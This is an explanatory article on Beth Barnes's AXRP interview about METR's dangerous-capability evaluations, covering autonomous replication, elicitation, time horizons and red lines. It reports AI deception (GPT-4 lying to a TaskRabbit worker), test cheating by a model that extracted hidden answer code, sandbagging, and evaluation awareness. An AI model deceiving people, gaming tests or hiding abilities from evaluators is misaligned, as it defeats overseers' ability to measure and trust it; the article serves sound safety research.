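# Beth Barnes on AXRP: how to test AI models for dangerous capabilities and act on the results

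## Why Barnes wanted to test models for autonomy first

Beth Barnes founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter"), a nonprofit that tests how dangerous the most advanced AI models could be. Daniel Filan interviewed her at length for episode 34 of AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI. The episode, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, came out on 28 July 2024 and covers how to find out whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what a company should do with the answer, and how far outsiders can check it.

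Barnes had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies that build such models. She left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, where she and Paul Christiano worked on what a responsible AI company should commit to. Their work grew into a team called ARC Evals. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it took the name METR that December. Barnes became head of research in April 2024, three months before the episode.

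Barnes told Filan that METR's mission is to "have the world not be taken by surprise by dangerous AI stuff happening". Its staff work out how an AI system could do serious harm, build tests for the abilities this would require, and advise companies and governments on precautions. The advice took up about a tenth of the organisation at the time.

### How an evaluation differs from a benchmark

METR calls its tests evaluations, or evals, though Barnes did not much care about the word. She cared more that a test starts from a threat model, a concrete account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. She works backwards from that to something she can measure. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are usually data sets, and their makers often have some abstract ability in mind or no particular purpose.

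Barnes uses "evaluation" to mean a whole procedure. Testers first use one set of tasks to draw out the model's best performance and remove failures unrelated to its ability. They then measure the model on a separate set and look for signs that the measurement has gone wrong. The package METR released for testing autonomous abilities therefore includes tasks, software, guidelines, and an example of how to run the procedure.

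The procedure also has to end with a statement of what the result proves. METR (2024) gave one in its example protocol, which scores a model by the length of the tasks it can do, measured in the hours a skilled human would need. METR judged that a model scoring below one hour is unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe through autonomous action, even if its developer goes on to build a version with four times the effective computing power. METR called this a very conservative bound and said it could not yet defend a fuller mapping from scores to precautions. Still, unlike a percentage on a multiple-choice test, it is a claim about danger that someone could dispute.

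Barnes would have liked a quicker test that looked only for the one mental skill holding models back, but she doubted that anyone could pick out that skill in advance. People have repeatedly said that some task needs general intelligence, and then a model has done it in an unexpected way. Similarly, a medical exam predicts fairly well how good a doctor a person will be, but it is a much worse predictor for a model. Benchmark makers also favour questions that they can scrape from the internet or that people can label quickly, and models tend to master those first. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a METR paper that Barnes co-wrote, likewise argued that benchmarks mostly measure short, self-contained exercises, while danger depends on what a system does in the real world.

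### Safe because incapable

In 2024, Barnes thought the case that AI models were safe rested on what they could not do. If a model could do no great harm even when it used its full abilities and someone had stolen it, removed its safeguards and directed it to the most harmful ends possible, nobody would need to know its aims. That would simplify safety testing considerably, because a model's aims are much harder to test than its abilities.

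Kinniment and colleagues applied this reasoning to four agents, which they built by connecting OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to programs that let the models run code and, in most cases, browse the web. They gave the agents twelve tasks that any system able to survive on its own in the wild should mostly be able to complete, so that failure would be evidence against that ability. The agents completed only the easiest ones. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from able to sustain themselves, but they did not extend the conclusion to the underlying models, because further training or better software might produce a stronger agent from the same model. The safety case was therefore incomplete from the start, and how much it left uncertain depended on how hard the testers had tried to build capable agents.

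Barnes expected that developers would eventually be unable to argue that a model was safe because it was incapable of serious harm. They would then need evidence that their monitoring and restrictions would work against a capable model and, later, evidence that the model would not try to do harm at all. She wanted METR to work on whichever kind of evidence the case for safety depended on at the time. METR now describes a similar shift in its own work, from measuring what agents can do towards studying whether they might act in ways no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain such behavior.

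A capability test can also stop reassuring people sooner than that. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, Barnes discussed models that reason at length, out of the tester's sight, before they answer. A weak model and a strong one that deliberately underperforms would then get the same score. She did not think such underperformance was likely. But a tester who cannot tell which kind of model they have is relying on what they already believed about it, because the test adds little evidence.

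### Which danger comes first

Barnes wanted to start with autonomy because METR was looking for the easiest way models could do something really destructive before they were far beyond humans at any particular thing. A model that could invent working nanotechnology would plainly be dangerous, but much less capable models might be dangerous too.

Even an AI system with ordinary expert skills differs from a human expert in speed and scale, and as software it can run in many places at once. Barnes wondered how much of the world's safety depends on the difficulty of recruiting large numbers of clever people to a destructive cause. A terrorist group with a good enough model would not have that difficulty. Its workforce would grow with the computing power it could get, including any it seized by cyberattack. She was unsure how strong this argument was. If it is right, the point to watch for is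 when the damage a model can do stops depending on the few humans who started it.

The next step in the argument is to compare two copies of the same model. One runs inside a product, where each instance knows nothing of the others and an operator can switch it off. The other can acquire money and servers, keep notes and send messages to other copies of itself. The free copy can do any harm the confined one can, so it becomes dangerous at the same level of skill or, more likely, a lower one. Filan summarized this by saying that dangerous unconstrained AIs will come before dangerous constrained ones, because it is easier to be dangerous without constraints.

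METR's name for what the free copy can do is autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. Kinniment and colleagues count a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can, without human help:

- make money, for instance by freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install itself on new machines and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

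They deliberately left out the ability to escape from a developer's servers because they wanted a result that would still hold if someone had already stolen the model.

The comparison of the two copies shows that a free model needs less capability to do harm than one confined to a product, but it doesn't show that models will learn to operate independently before they can do harm from inside a product. Barnes was making an empirical bet that they would. That seems to me a reasonable bet for 2024, because renting servers and noticing one's own mistakes look easier than causing a disaster through many separate conversations, none of which can build on the last.

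Her other argument is that earlier findings about a model's other abilities become much less reliable once it can gather resources and experiment on itself. Suppose METR has concluded that a model cannot design a biological weapon. That conclusion rests on a limited search for ways to make the model succeed; METR designed its 2024 protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. A model that could earn billions and run many copies of itself could search much harder, by trying out new tools and prompts on itself and checking which designs work. Kinniment and colleagues describe thousands or millions of copies and years of running time, and say the copies might fine-tune themselves or train more capable successors. I think this is the better of her two arguments, because it gives a reason to test for autonomy even if some other danger is more likely to kill people.

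*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) did not separate those two claims. It treated ARA as a main threat in its own right and called for a nonproliferation treaty. Segerie argued that once an agent can pay for its own servers and hide, nobody may be able to remove it, and competition among its copies would favour those best at surviving. A commenter under the post was unconvinced, arguing that rogue agents would live on the fringes of society, hunted by the authorities. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading companies with far less computing power. Meanwhile, people would be deploying millions of other models on purpose, some of them on very sensitive work. The commenter thought ARA had begun as a convenient proxy for danger and that readers had mistaken it for the danger itself. Another commenter replied that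 ruling out ARA was still a fairly natural way to rule out most of the direct danger.

Barnes's view is closer to that reply than to Segerie's. She told Filan she was not claiming that most of the risk comes from ARA, only that it might come first. But the point about deliberate deployment does count against her argument, because a model doesn't need to be able to obtain money, servers and authority if a company gives them to it. Testing whether the model can seize resources would do little to show how it would use resources it was given. METR itself observed in a March 2025 comment on the US government's AI plans that once systems can finish tasks without people, cost and speed will give organisations strong reasons to remove the people.

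### Why METR turned to AI research

By the time of the interview, METR was putting much of its effort into testing for a related ability, AI research and development (AI R&D). It was building tasks that a research engineer at a leading company could finish in a day or a few days. In a May 2024 hiring notice, METR said it focused on AI R&D because it is hard to bound the risk from systems that can substantially improve themselves. If AI systems could automate AI research, new dangerous abilities might appear faster than anyone could respond, in what METR called a "capabilities explosion". METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* later cited economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate happen within months.

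Barnes gave Filan two reasons of her own. The other risks a developer worries about might arrive very soon after models start to speed up research. And if the developer's security is poor, someone could steal the model and use it to bring about those risks quickly.

Filan found it odd that METR was testing for an ability that it did not fear directly, only for what might follow. Barnes said that her colleagues held slightly different views, but that she leaned towards calling it a "type error" to list AI R&D as a threat model at all. In her view, it belongs in the separate calculation of how early a developer must act, and so how large a safety margin it needs, because faster research is not itself an account of how people come to harm. If a dangerous ability is two years away at the present pace and AI makes research four times as fast, the ability will arrive in six months, and precautions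 that would have been ready in time will be late.

She then partly withdrew the point as pedantic, since a great acceleration of AI research "would just be kind of scary". I think it matters more than that, because it affects what a developer should do when a model passes the test. A developer would naturally guard against that one use if AI R&D were a threat like the others, but if it is a matter of timing, the developer needs every other precaution sooner, especially security against theft. METR's plans fitted the view that it is a matter of timing, since the hiring notice describes tests to decide when a developer needs information security that can withstand attacks by states.

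### What the argument leaves out

Barnes granted that other people needed to test for other things. Of these, persuasion least weakens her case for starting with autonomy. She thought it hard to test, because experiments on people are slow and expensive, and she doubted that models could do vast harm by persuasion before they could plan and gather resources. Instances of today's models have no information about what the others are doing, so to run a campaign together they would have to be extraordinarily persuasive, coordinate without communicating, or leave each other notes in an internal code that humans cannot read. She wanted somebody to work out these scenarios in detail. The use of an unreadable code has since become less remote. In 2025 she told 80,000 Hours that people were actively trying to replace a model's written reasoning with lists of numbers that it passes to itself.

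Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are a harder case. Barnes left testing for these risks to groups with expertise in those fields, but worried that they would not know how to get the best out of a model. They might ask it once, see it fail and declare it harmless, when it would have succeeded with a computer, the right tools and some time. She admitted that METR, by contrast, knew too little about the specialist subjects. Filan suggested that this was a practical reason to begin with AI research, where the same people are experts on both the task and the model. Barnes agreed, and said she had not thought of that.

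METR's 2024 protocol lists dangers that its tests would not catch, including a model that gives advice or technical insight to people who want to engineer a pandemic. Such a model needs no autonomy, because the people supply the money, persistence and memory. Barnes compared a free model with a confined one, but a confined model helping a determined human could turn out to be dangerous before either would on its own.

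The argument for testing autonomy first applies even less to specialised scientific systems. Barnes thought it quite plausible that something like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would let someone make a far worse biological weapon than they otherwise could. Such a system might fail every test of autonomy and still be just as dangerous. She said METR was "just totally not covering that". She hoped other people were keeping an eye on it, but didn't say who.

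## Building a test and getting a model's best performance

METR builds a test by working along a chain that, as Barnes described it to Filan, runs from what actually happens in the world to something METR can measure easily and often. Each step towards that measurement makes the test easier to run but less like the danger it stands for.

### From a harm to a task

Nobody can test for a catastrophe directly, so the first step is to write down a threat model, which describes one way a catastrophe could happen. A test based on that threat model gives no information about other ways the harm could come about.

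Testers next work out what the model would have to do in that story. Barnes's example is a model that is loose in the world and needs computers powerful enough to run on. It might have to find criminal groups that will rent it servers while a government tries to prevent this. The testers' answer is partly guesswork. If the model could get computing power more easily, they would be measuring an ability it doesn't need.

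Testers then have to turn the activity into a task they can code and run repeatedly. They can't have the model deal with real criminals, so they need a legal imitation, which leaves out the police and the sellers who might take the money and disappear. Barnes thought the most realistic task would be long, perhaps several weeks of work costing thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in computing. At that price METR could afford only a few attempts, so luck would have a large effect on the result.

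METR therefore wants many shorter, cheaper tasks, such as renting a server or getting a program to run on an unfamiliar machine. The average over many tasks is steadier, but it doesn't show whether the model could combine these steps to complete a longer job. An agent that has a 90% chance of getting each of twenty steps right, and can't recover from a mistake, will finish the whole job only about 12% of the time. Short tasks may not distinguish it from an agent that makes as many mistakes but notices and fixes them.

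Barnes hoped to go further and reduce the tasks to a data set of key decisions. Testers would show the model a job in progress and ask whether a proposed next step was right, or which strategy suited the situation. These questions are quick to run and might let testers predict what the next generation of models can do. But in real work, nobody tells the model when it has reached a key decision.

In 2024, METR's tasks were only loosely connected to the start of this chain. METR acknowledged in its guide to testing for autonomy that they measured something more like the ability to do professional-level engineering and research in many fields. It wanted tasks with clearer links to the steps in concrete threat models. This weakness matters more when a model scores high. A model that can't do ordinary engineering probably can't find and run illicit servers either, but one that can do ordinary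 engineering may or may not be able to.

### Faults in the tasks

Barnes compared designing tasks to designing job interviews. A candidate can fail through bad luck, or by misreading an instruction that seemed obvious to the person who wrote it. A candidate can also pass because they happen to have seen a very similar problem before.

Even experts run into this. METR asked a research engineer from Anthropic to try one of its AI research tasks, and the engineer scored zero after spending all the time on one ambitious idea that didn't work. A few simple improvements would have earned some points. METR was designing such tasks as warning lines. One tested whether a model could cut the cost of running an AI system by as much as a top research engineer could in a day. If METR had relied on the engineer's score alone, it would have badly misjudged how hard the task was.

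Other faults are technical. A researcher might check on a laptop that a task is possible, but when the model attempts it from a data centre, a website blocks it as a bot. The block makes the task impossible, but the failure looks like a lack of ability. This kind of error is worrying in a safety test because it makes the model look safer than it is.

Harder tasks are also harder to check. If only top machine-learning engineers can do a task, few people can try it for METR, and each trial takes longer. Barnes said finding faults was tedious and most people didn't want to do it. She described people making strong claims about models' limits based on data sets in which a fifth of the answers seemed wrong.

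Most of these faults make a model look weaker than it is. By 2026 METR also had a serious problem with models exploiting faults in the tasks to get better scores. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

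METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. It was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

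### Tuning on one set, measuring on another

Even a sound task measures only what the model does with the prompt and tools that testers give it. Elicitation means finding better prompts and tools, and giving the model extra training, to draw out its best performance. Filan raised the objection that if testers search until they find a prompt that makes a model do something amazing, they may have done the clever part themselves.

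This is why Barnes's procedure uses two sets of tasks, a development set for tuning and a test set for measuring. In Filan's example, testers start with 50 worrying tasks, find the setup that works best on 10, and then try it on the other 40. Barnes thought it was fair to count the gain from a prompt that helps across a wide range of tasks, since anyone could use that prompt all the time.

Suppose a model starts with a 20% success rate on both sets, and tuning raises this to 70% on the 10 development tasks but only to 30% on the 40 test tasks. The testers should report 30%, because most of the gain on the development tasks came from fitting the setup to those tasks. The test set is also small. If its tasks are independent draws from the kind of work in question, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 44%. That interval includes the original 20%, so the testers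 can't be confident that the tuning helped.

This interval doesn't account for the difference between the tasks and the real world. Barnes wanted the development set to differ from the test set about as much as the test set differs from the real activity. The simplest way to do this is to make the tasks varied and split them at random. If testers know that all their tasks are narrower than the real activity, they may need to make the two sets differ on purpose.

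METR (2024) also set rules for failures that remain. Testers should remove a "spurious" failure, one that doesn't reflect a real limit on the model, even if it turns up during the final measurement. They can fix the cause and run the task again, patch that attempt by hand, or count it as a success. They should try to overcome real weaknesses while working on the development set, but not once the final measurement begins. These rules prevent spurious failures from making a model look safe, but someone has to read the attempts and decide which failures are spurious, which METR acknowledged could take a lot of labour.

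### The early test of GPT-4

METR, then called ARC Evals, could not work this way when it tested an early version of GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023. OpenAI had invited it to join a wider programme of outside testing but did not let it fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). The researchers instead compensated by hand for some of the faults they thought fine-tuning would remove.

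GPT-4 often described text that wasn't there, and the researchers corrected it. They also reminded it of instructions it had forgotten from earlier in a session. It was also very bad at using websites. The researchers tried software made for blind people, but the software couldn't handle JavaScript, which many sites need, so a person stood in for the browser. The model could ask this person to describe a page, click a button or type in a box.

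Barnes expected developers to solve these problems soon. If every task failed at the same fixable point, METR would learn nothing about the later steps. Removing the obstacle let it see whether the model finished the task or got stuck again. GPT-4 kept getting stuck. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) stated that ARC had found the model ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. It also stated that a reliable judgement would require tests on the final version and fine-tuning by ARC.

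Filan described the result as a soft upper bound, and Barnes agreed. If a model fails even with help, it would presumably do no better without it, so its real ability should lie below the level tested. The bound is soft because the researchers could help only with the problems they had noticed, and some untried technique might have made the model much better. METR had forecast how quickly the public would get GPT-4 to do things that METR thought it couldn't. Barnes said the public's actual progress was at the low end of those forecasts. That is decent evidence that the test was roughly right, although it came only after the release.

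In a famous episode from this work, GPT-4 persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Boing Boing (2023) remarked that "apparently anything is possible" and told the story as though the model had thought of hiring someone when it found it couldn't solve the puzzle.

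METR's *The TaskRabbit example* gives a less impressive account. The researchers had told the model that its task was to hire a human, and had given it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. The worker was supposed to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. When a CAPTCHA came up on the new account, the model proposed giving it to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. A researcher deleted that step and added a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model did come up with the lie without help. By the time it submitted the worker's last answer, the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the session.

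The paper *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the story and also stresses how much the researchers contributed. Barnes was surprised by the attention it got and told Filan that the episode was "more just us messing around" than a demonstration of any capability. The episode is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 would deceive someone to finish a task, but very poor evidence that it could plan such a task alone.

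Kinniment and colleagues gave their four agents much less help. Researchers stepped in only when a model refused to do something, not when an agent was stuck. The twelve tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to tricking a named person into giving up a login. Each agent tried each task only once, which left a lot to chance. Of the 48 attempts, nine succeeded and three partly succeeded. All four agents failed to count the dogs in a picture, but METR later said that other agents had solved, or nearly solved, that task.

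### When the model holds back

Even if testers do all this well, the score may be too low because the model is sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability, deliberately or not. Barnes thought accidental sandbagging was almost the normal state of a language model. A model that has learned to predict text may imitate someone who gets the answer wrong. It may also give up early or ask for help from a user who doesn't exist.

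In 2024 Barnes was not worried about strategic sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose so that people will trust it with more power. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To hide such a scheme from anyone reading its output, it would have had to work the scheme out within the computation for a single token. That would have taken far more advanced reasoning than models could manage even when they reasoned at length in writing, and the model would have had to do it consistently. Abilities had also risen fairly steadily from one model to the next. If the latest model was sandbagging, then either it had suddenly become much more capable or its weaker predecessors had been sandbagging too, and she found both implausible.

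However, she expected the danger to grow, and was most concerned about a model that holds back during trial-and-error training. Such training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so it can't draw out an ability if the model never attempts the task. Barnes guessed that existing models could already hold back in this way if a prompt told them to.

Her proposed check was to fine-tune the model on known good solutions. This training pushes directly towards the right behaviour, so a model could resist it only by controlling how the training changed it, which she thought was much harder. If the model can then do the task, it has the ability, and the developer should take appropriate precautions. But the check needs example solutions, which nobody has for tasks beyond human ability. A model might also fail to learn the human method even though it can do the task another way. And a higher score after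 training doesn't prove that the model was holding back before, because it may have gained the ability from the training.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this check in practice. The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours without training the models, it classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train them, it classified two correctly, the same score it would have got by accusing all five.

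The second team did much better at recovering the hidden abilities than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the honest ones too, as Barnes had warned. This matters less to testers who want an upper bound, because they would use the higher score either way. Training on examples from other tasks did not work, so testers need a good solution to the same kind of task they are worried about. The researchers also cautioned that models trained to underperform may be easier to correct than models that have their own reasons for it. Their questions had clear right answers, so examples were much easier to provide than they would be for a research project lasting weeks.

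A model that holds back only on tests must be able to recognise them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this ability in the internal activity of six models. In all six, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the information is present inside the models, but not that it affects their answers.

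What a model writes may not reveal whether it has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the AI Security Institute on two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When researchers asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified a test 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. The rate at which the models mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Testers who counted only these spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

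Recognising a test is much easier than planning how to fail it convincingly, so these results don't overturn Barnes's 2024 argument, but they make it more important for testers to see a model's reasoning. METR (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice the clue's use. METR reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, along with a checklist of assurances, before judging that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming.

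### The search for an upper bound

To argue that a model is safe because it is incapable, one has to know what it can't do. Barnes told Filan that nobody had good evidence of this kind. She would have been much more reassured by a skill that was plainly necessary for dangerous work and that a model couldn't learn even from many examples. Her example was recognising that a plan is failing or that it is time to start again. METR tried for a while to build a data set of examples of this skill, then moved on to other work. She said that in most cases a model given a reasonably large set of examples would do about as well as people did.

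The remaining option was to find tasks that the model failed, which soon became difficult. METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, two months after the interview. METR could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities in the time it had. Small changes to the agent software had improved performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

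By June 2026 METR was running out of tasks hard enough to find the limits of the best models. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It still made mistakes, sometimes misreading subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. But these tasks could not bound the model's abilities, METR concluded, and to do so by testing alone METR would need to develop more hard tasks.

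METR therefore relied instead on the trend in AI capabilities and what it knew about earlier models, and found the results consistent with a model roughly on that trend. Anthropic also shared a little more information that supported this reading. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development on leading-edge projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. It used similar evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol later that month, when cheating had made METR's own measurement unusable.

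This is a sensible way to estimate what a new model can do, but a poor substitute for an upper bound. A trend is least useful when a model departs from it, which is when a warning would matter most. If a model can already do many of the tasks, an ordinary advance and a much larger one can also produce similar scores. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, placed the model on the expected trend and well below the company's human engineers at AI research. It described METR's testing as consistent with that conclusion, which METR had reached partly by using information from Anthropic.

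## Setting a red line and a safety margin

Researchers need a measure of AI abilities before they can extend a trend in them, as METR had to do by mid-2026. In 2024 Barnes told Filan that the biggest obstacle to setting safety margins was the lack of "a good y-axis", a scale of dangerous capability on which researchers could place successive models. She worried less about the horizontal axis, which could be time, training compute, effort spent on elicitation or several other things. Researchers already had smooth curves showing how larger models get better at predicting web text, but nobody knew how that ability related to risk.

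The scale has to extend to the level of capability people are worried about, and its steps have to be the same size throughout. If nine of a test's ten tasks take a person a few minutes and the last takes a month, a model that quickly goes from passing two tasks to passing nine will seem close to passing the tenth, when it may be years away. Barnes suggested choosing or weighting the tasks to avoid this, or building families of nested tasks in which each task relates to its subtasks in the same way that those subtasks relate to their own.

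Filan wondered whether any of this could work without a proper definition of a capability. Barnes thought a rough one would be enough: a model has a capability if it can do most tasks of a certain kind. She found it much harder to predict when models will be able to do a given task.

### Human time as the scale

Barnes suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, or by what it would cost to hire someone to do it. Longer tasks are harder for models because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, and a model whose mistakes take more than an hour to fix for every hour of progress will never finish a long job. Long tasks are also expensive to train on. Barnes expected this scale to need corrections, because one model has the knowledge of many different experts, but models were especially bad at working out what a hidden function does by experimenting with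 it.

In March 2025, METR built a measure on this idea, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, which METR later tried to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol. In a summary with the same title, METR (2025) reported that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

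P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If b is 1, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. A model with a four-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of attempts at one-hour tasks and on about 11% of attempts at 32-hour tasks.

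Kwa and colleagues estimated a time horizon of about 50 minutes for the best model of the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That works out to a doubling every three and a half months, although two models are too few to establish a trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 revision, put the recent rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

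A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is closer to a new hire or freelancer than to someone who already knows the project.

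### Whether the steps are equal

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good y-axis, because it has no unit like the degree Celsius, which always represents the same amount of extra heat. Everything researchers measure is only a proxy for capability, so a small increase in a score could reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. On this view, a benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

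The time horizon does have uneven steps in at least one place. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a developer had set its warning at 4 minutes and its red line at 32, the three doublings between them would have provided very little safety margin.

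That objection is serious for the early part of the trend but weaker for a red line set among longer tasks, because Fithian found the relationship nearly straight outside the flat stretch. Lewis's broader point still stands, because a straight line on METR's tasks doesn't show that danger also rises in equal steps.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed more. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A developer needs to know a model's current horizon as well as how fast horizons are growing. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of a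 factor of 2.3 would change the warning time by more than four months.

A more practical difficulty is the shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228, it more than doubled the number lasting at least eight hours, but only to 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's response, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people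 at scoring philosophical arguments. Their failure to design useful evaluations directly affects METR, which is short of hard tests and can't yet rely on the models to write them.

Success on tidy tasks may also be weak evidence of success in ordinary research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from a general capability index with figures OpenAI and Google had released on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had already acknowledged that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that models do worse on messier tasks.

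For someone setting a red line, though, overestimating models' abilities is safer than underestimating them. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the recent rate, models would cross the line on METR's scale about a year and a half before they reached the same level in real work. A developer might find such an early alarm expensive and stop believing it. Naam also found that the gap was widening. If so, no fixed correction would convert one scale into the other.

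### How large a margin to leave

A red line is a measurable level of capability at which a developer must either have specified protections in place or stop. Barnes thought an alarm would be useful even if it went off only when a model had just become dangerous, because the harm wouldn't all happen at once. She worried that people might not have even that. Ideally, the alarm would go off earlier, leaving a safety margin before the model became dangerous.

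One way to get a buffer is to set the red line first and then choose a lower threshold. The other is to find the hardest test that a model would certainly pass before becoming dangerous, and treat passing it as the line until someone builds a harder test. The second method is cautious at first and becomes less so as the tests improve. The method is awkward in 2026, because if models pass the hardest test available, the developer has reached its line and should act accordingly, even if everyone suspects that the real danger is some way off.

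The margin has to cover at least two kinds of improvement. A company wants to know that a giant training run is safe before paying for it, so the margin must allow for what extra scale will add, as METR's 2024 protocol did. It must also allow for the better ways to use a model that people keep finding after training.

Barnes suggested that testers could instead build the margin into the test by giving the model hints, splitting the task into parts or allowing it an extremely large amount of computing power. Success with this help would be the warning, and the margin would be the gap between succeeding with help and succeeding alone. Testers wouldn't need a perfect scale, but they would still have to find out how long earlier models took to close that gap.

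She gave Filan an invented example of a margin on a ten-point scale. Suppose an elaborate scheme against the developer requires a capability of 6, while doing a great deal of useful research on AI alignment requires 5. Monitoring and other constraints lower the model's ability to scheme by 2 points. A model at 5 can do the research but can scheme only as well as an unconstrained model at 3. It would need to reach 8 for its schemes to work, so the developer has a margin of 3 points in which to use the model's research. If the constraints fail, the margin falls to 1. The subtraction also assumes that constraints hinder a strong model as much as a weak one, which is the equal-steps problem again.

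A developer can use the time horizon to convert such a margin into months. Suppose the red line is at tasks of 40 hours and the warning is at 5 hours, which is three doublings earlier. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues found, the developer has 21 months between the two. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the developer has about 11. A company that needs 18 months to protect its model against theft by a state would be ready in time at the slower rate but about seven months late at the faster one. The margin will be even shorter if AI is also speeding up AI research, which is why Barnes counted AI R&D as a matter of timing.

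### From one standard to many policies

A red line is useful only if somebody has agreed to act on it. In late 2022 Barnes, Paul Christiano and Hjalmar Wijk, then at ARC Evals, began working out what AI companies should commit to. They first considered asking each company to write a safety case, an argument that its system is safe, and having somebody else review it. They later leaned towards a common standard that would require particular precautions after particular test results.

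This led to the responsible scaling policy, or RSP, in which a developer names the conditions under which it will not scale further. Barnes told Filan that this central idea came mostly from her group, though Anthropic had done some thinking of its own. Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions. The British government pushed for such policies at its AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, and a number of companies signed a commitment to write one at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

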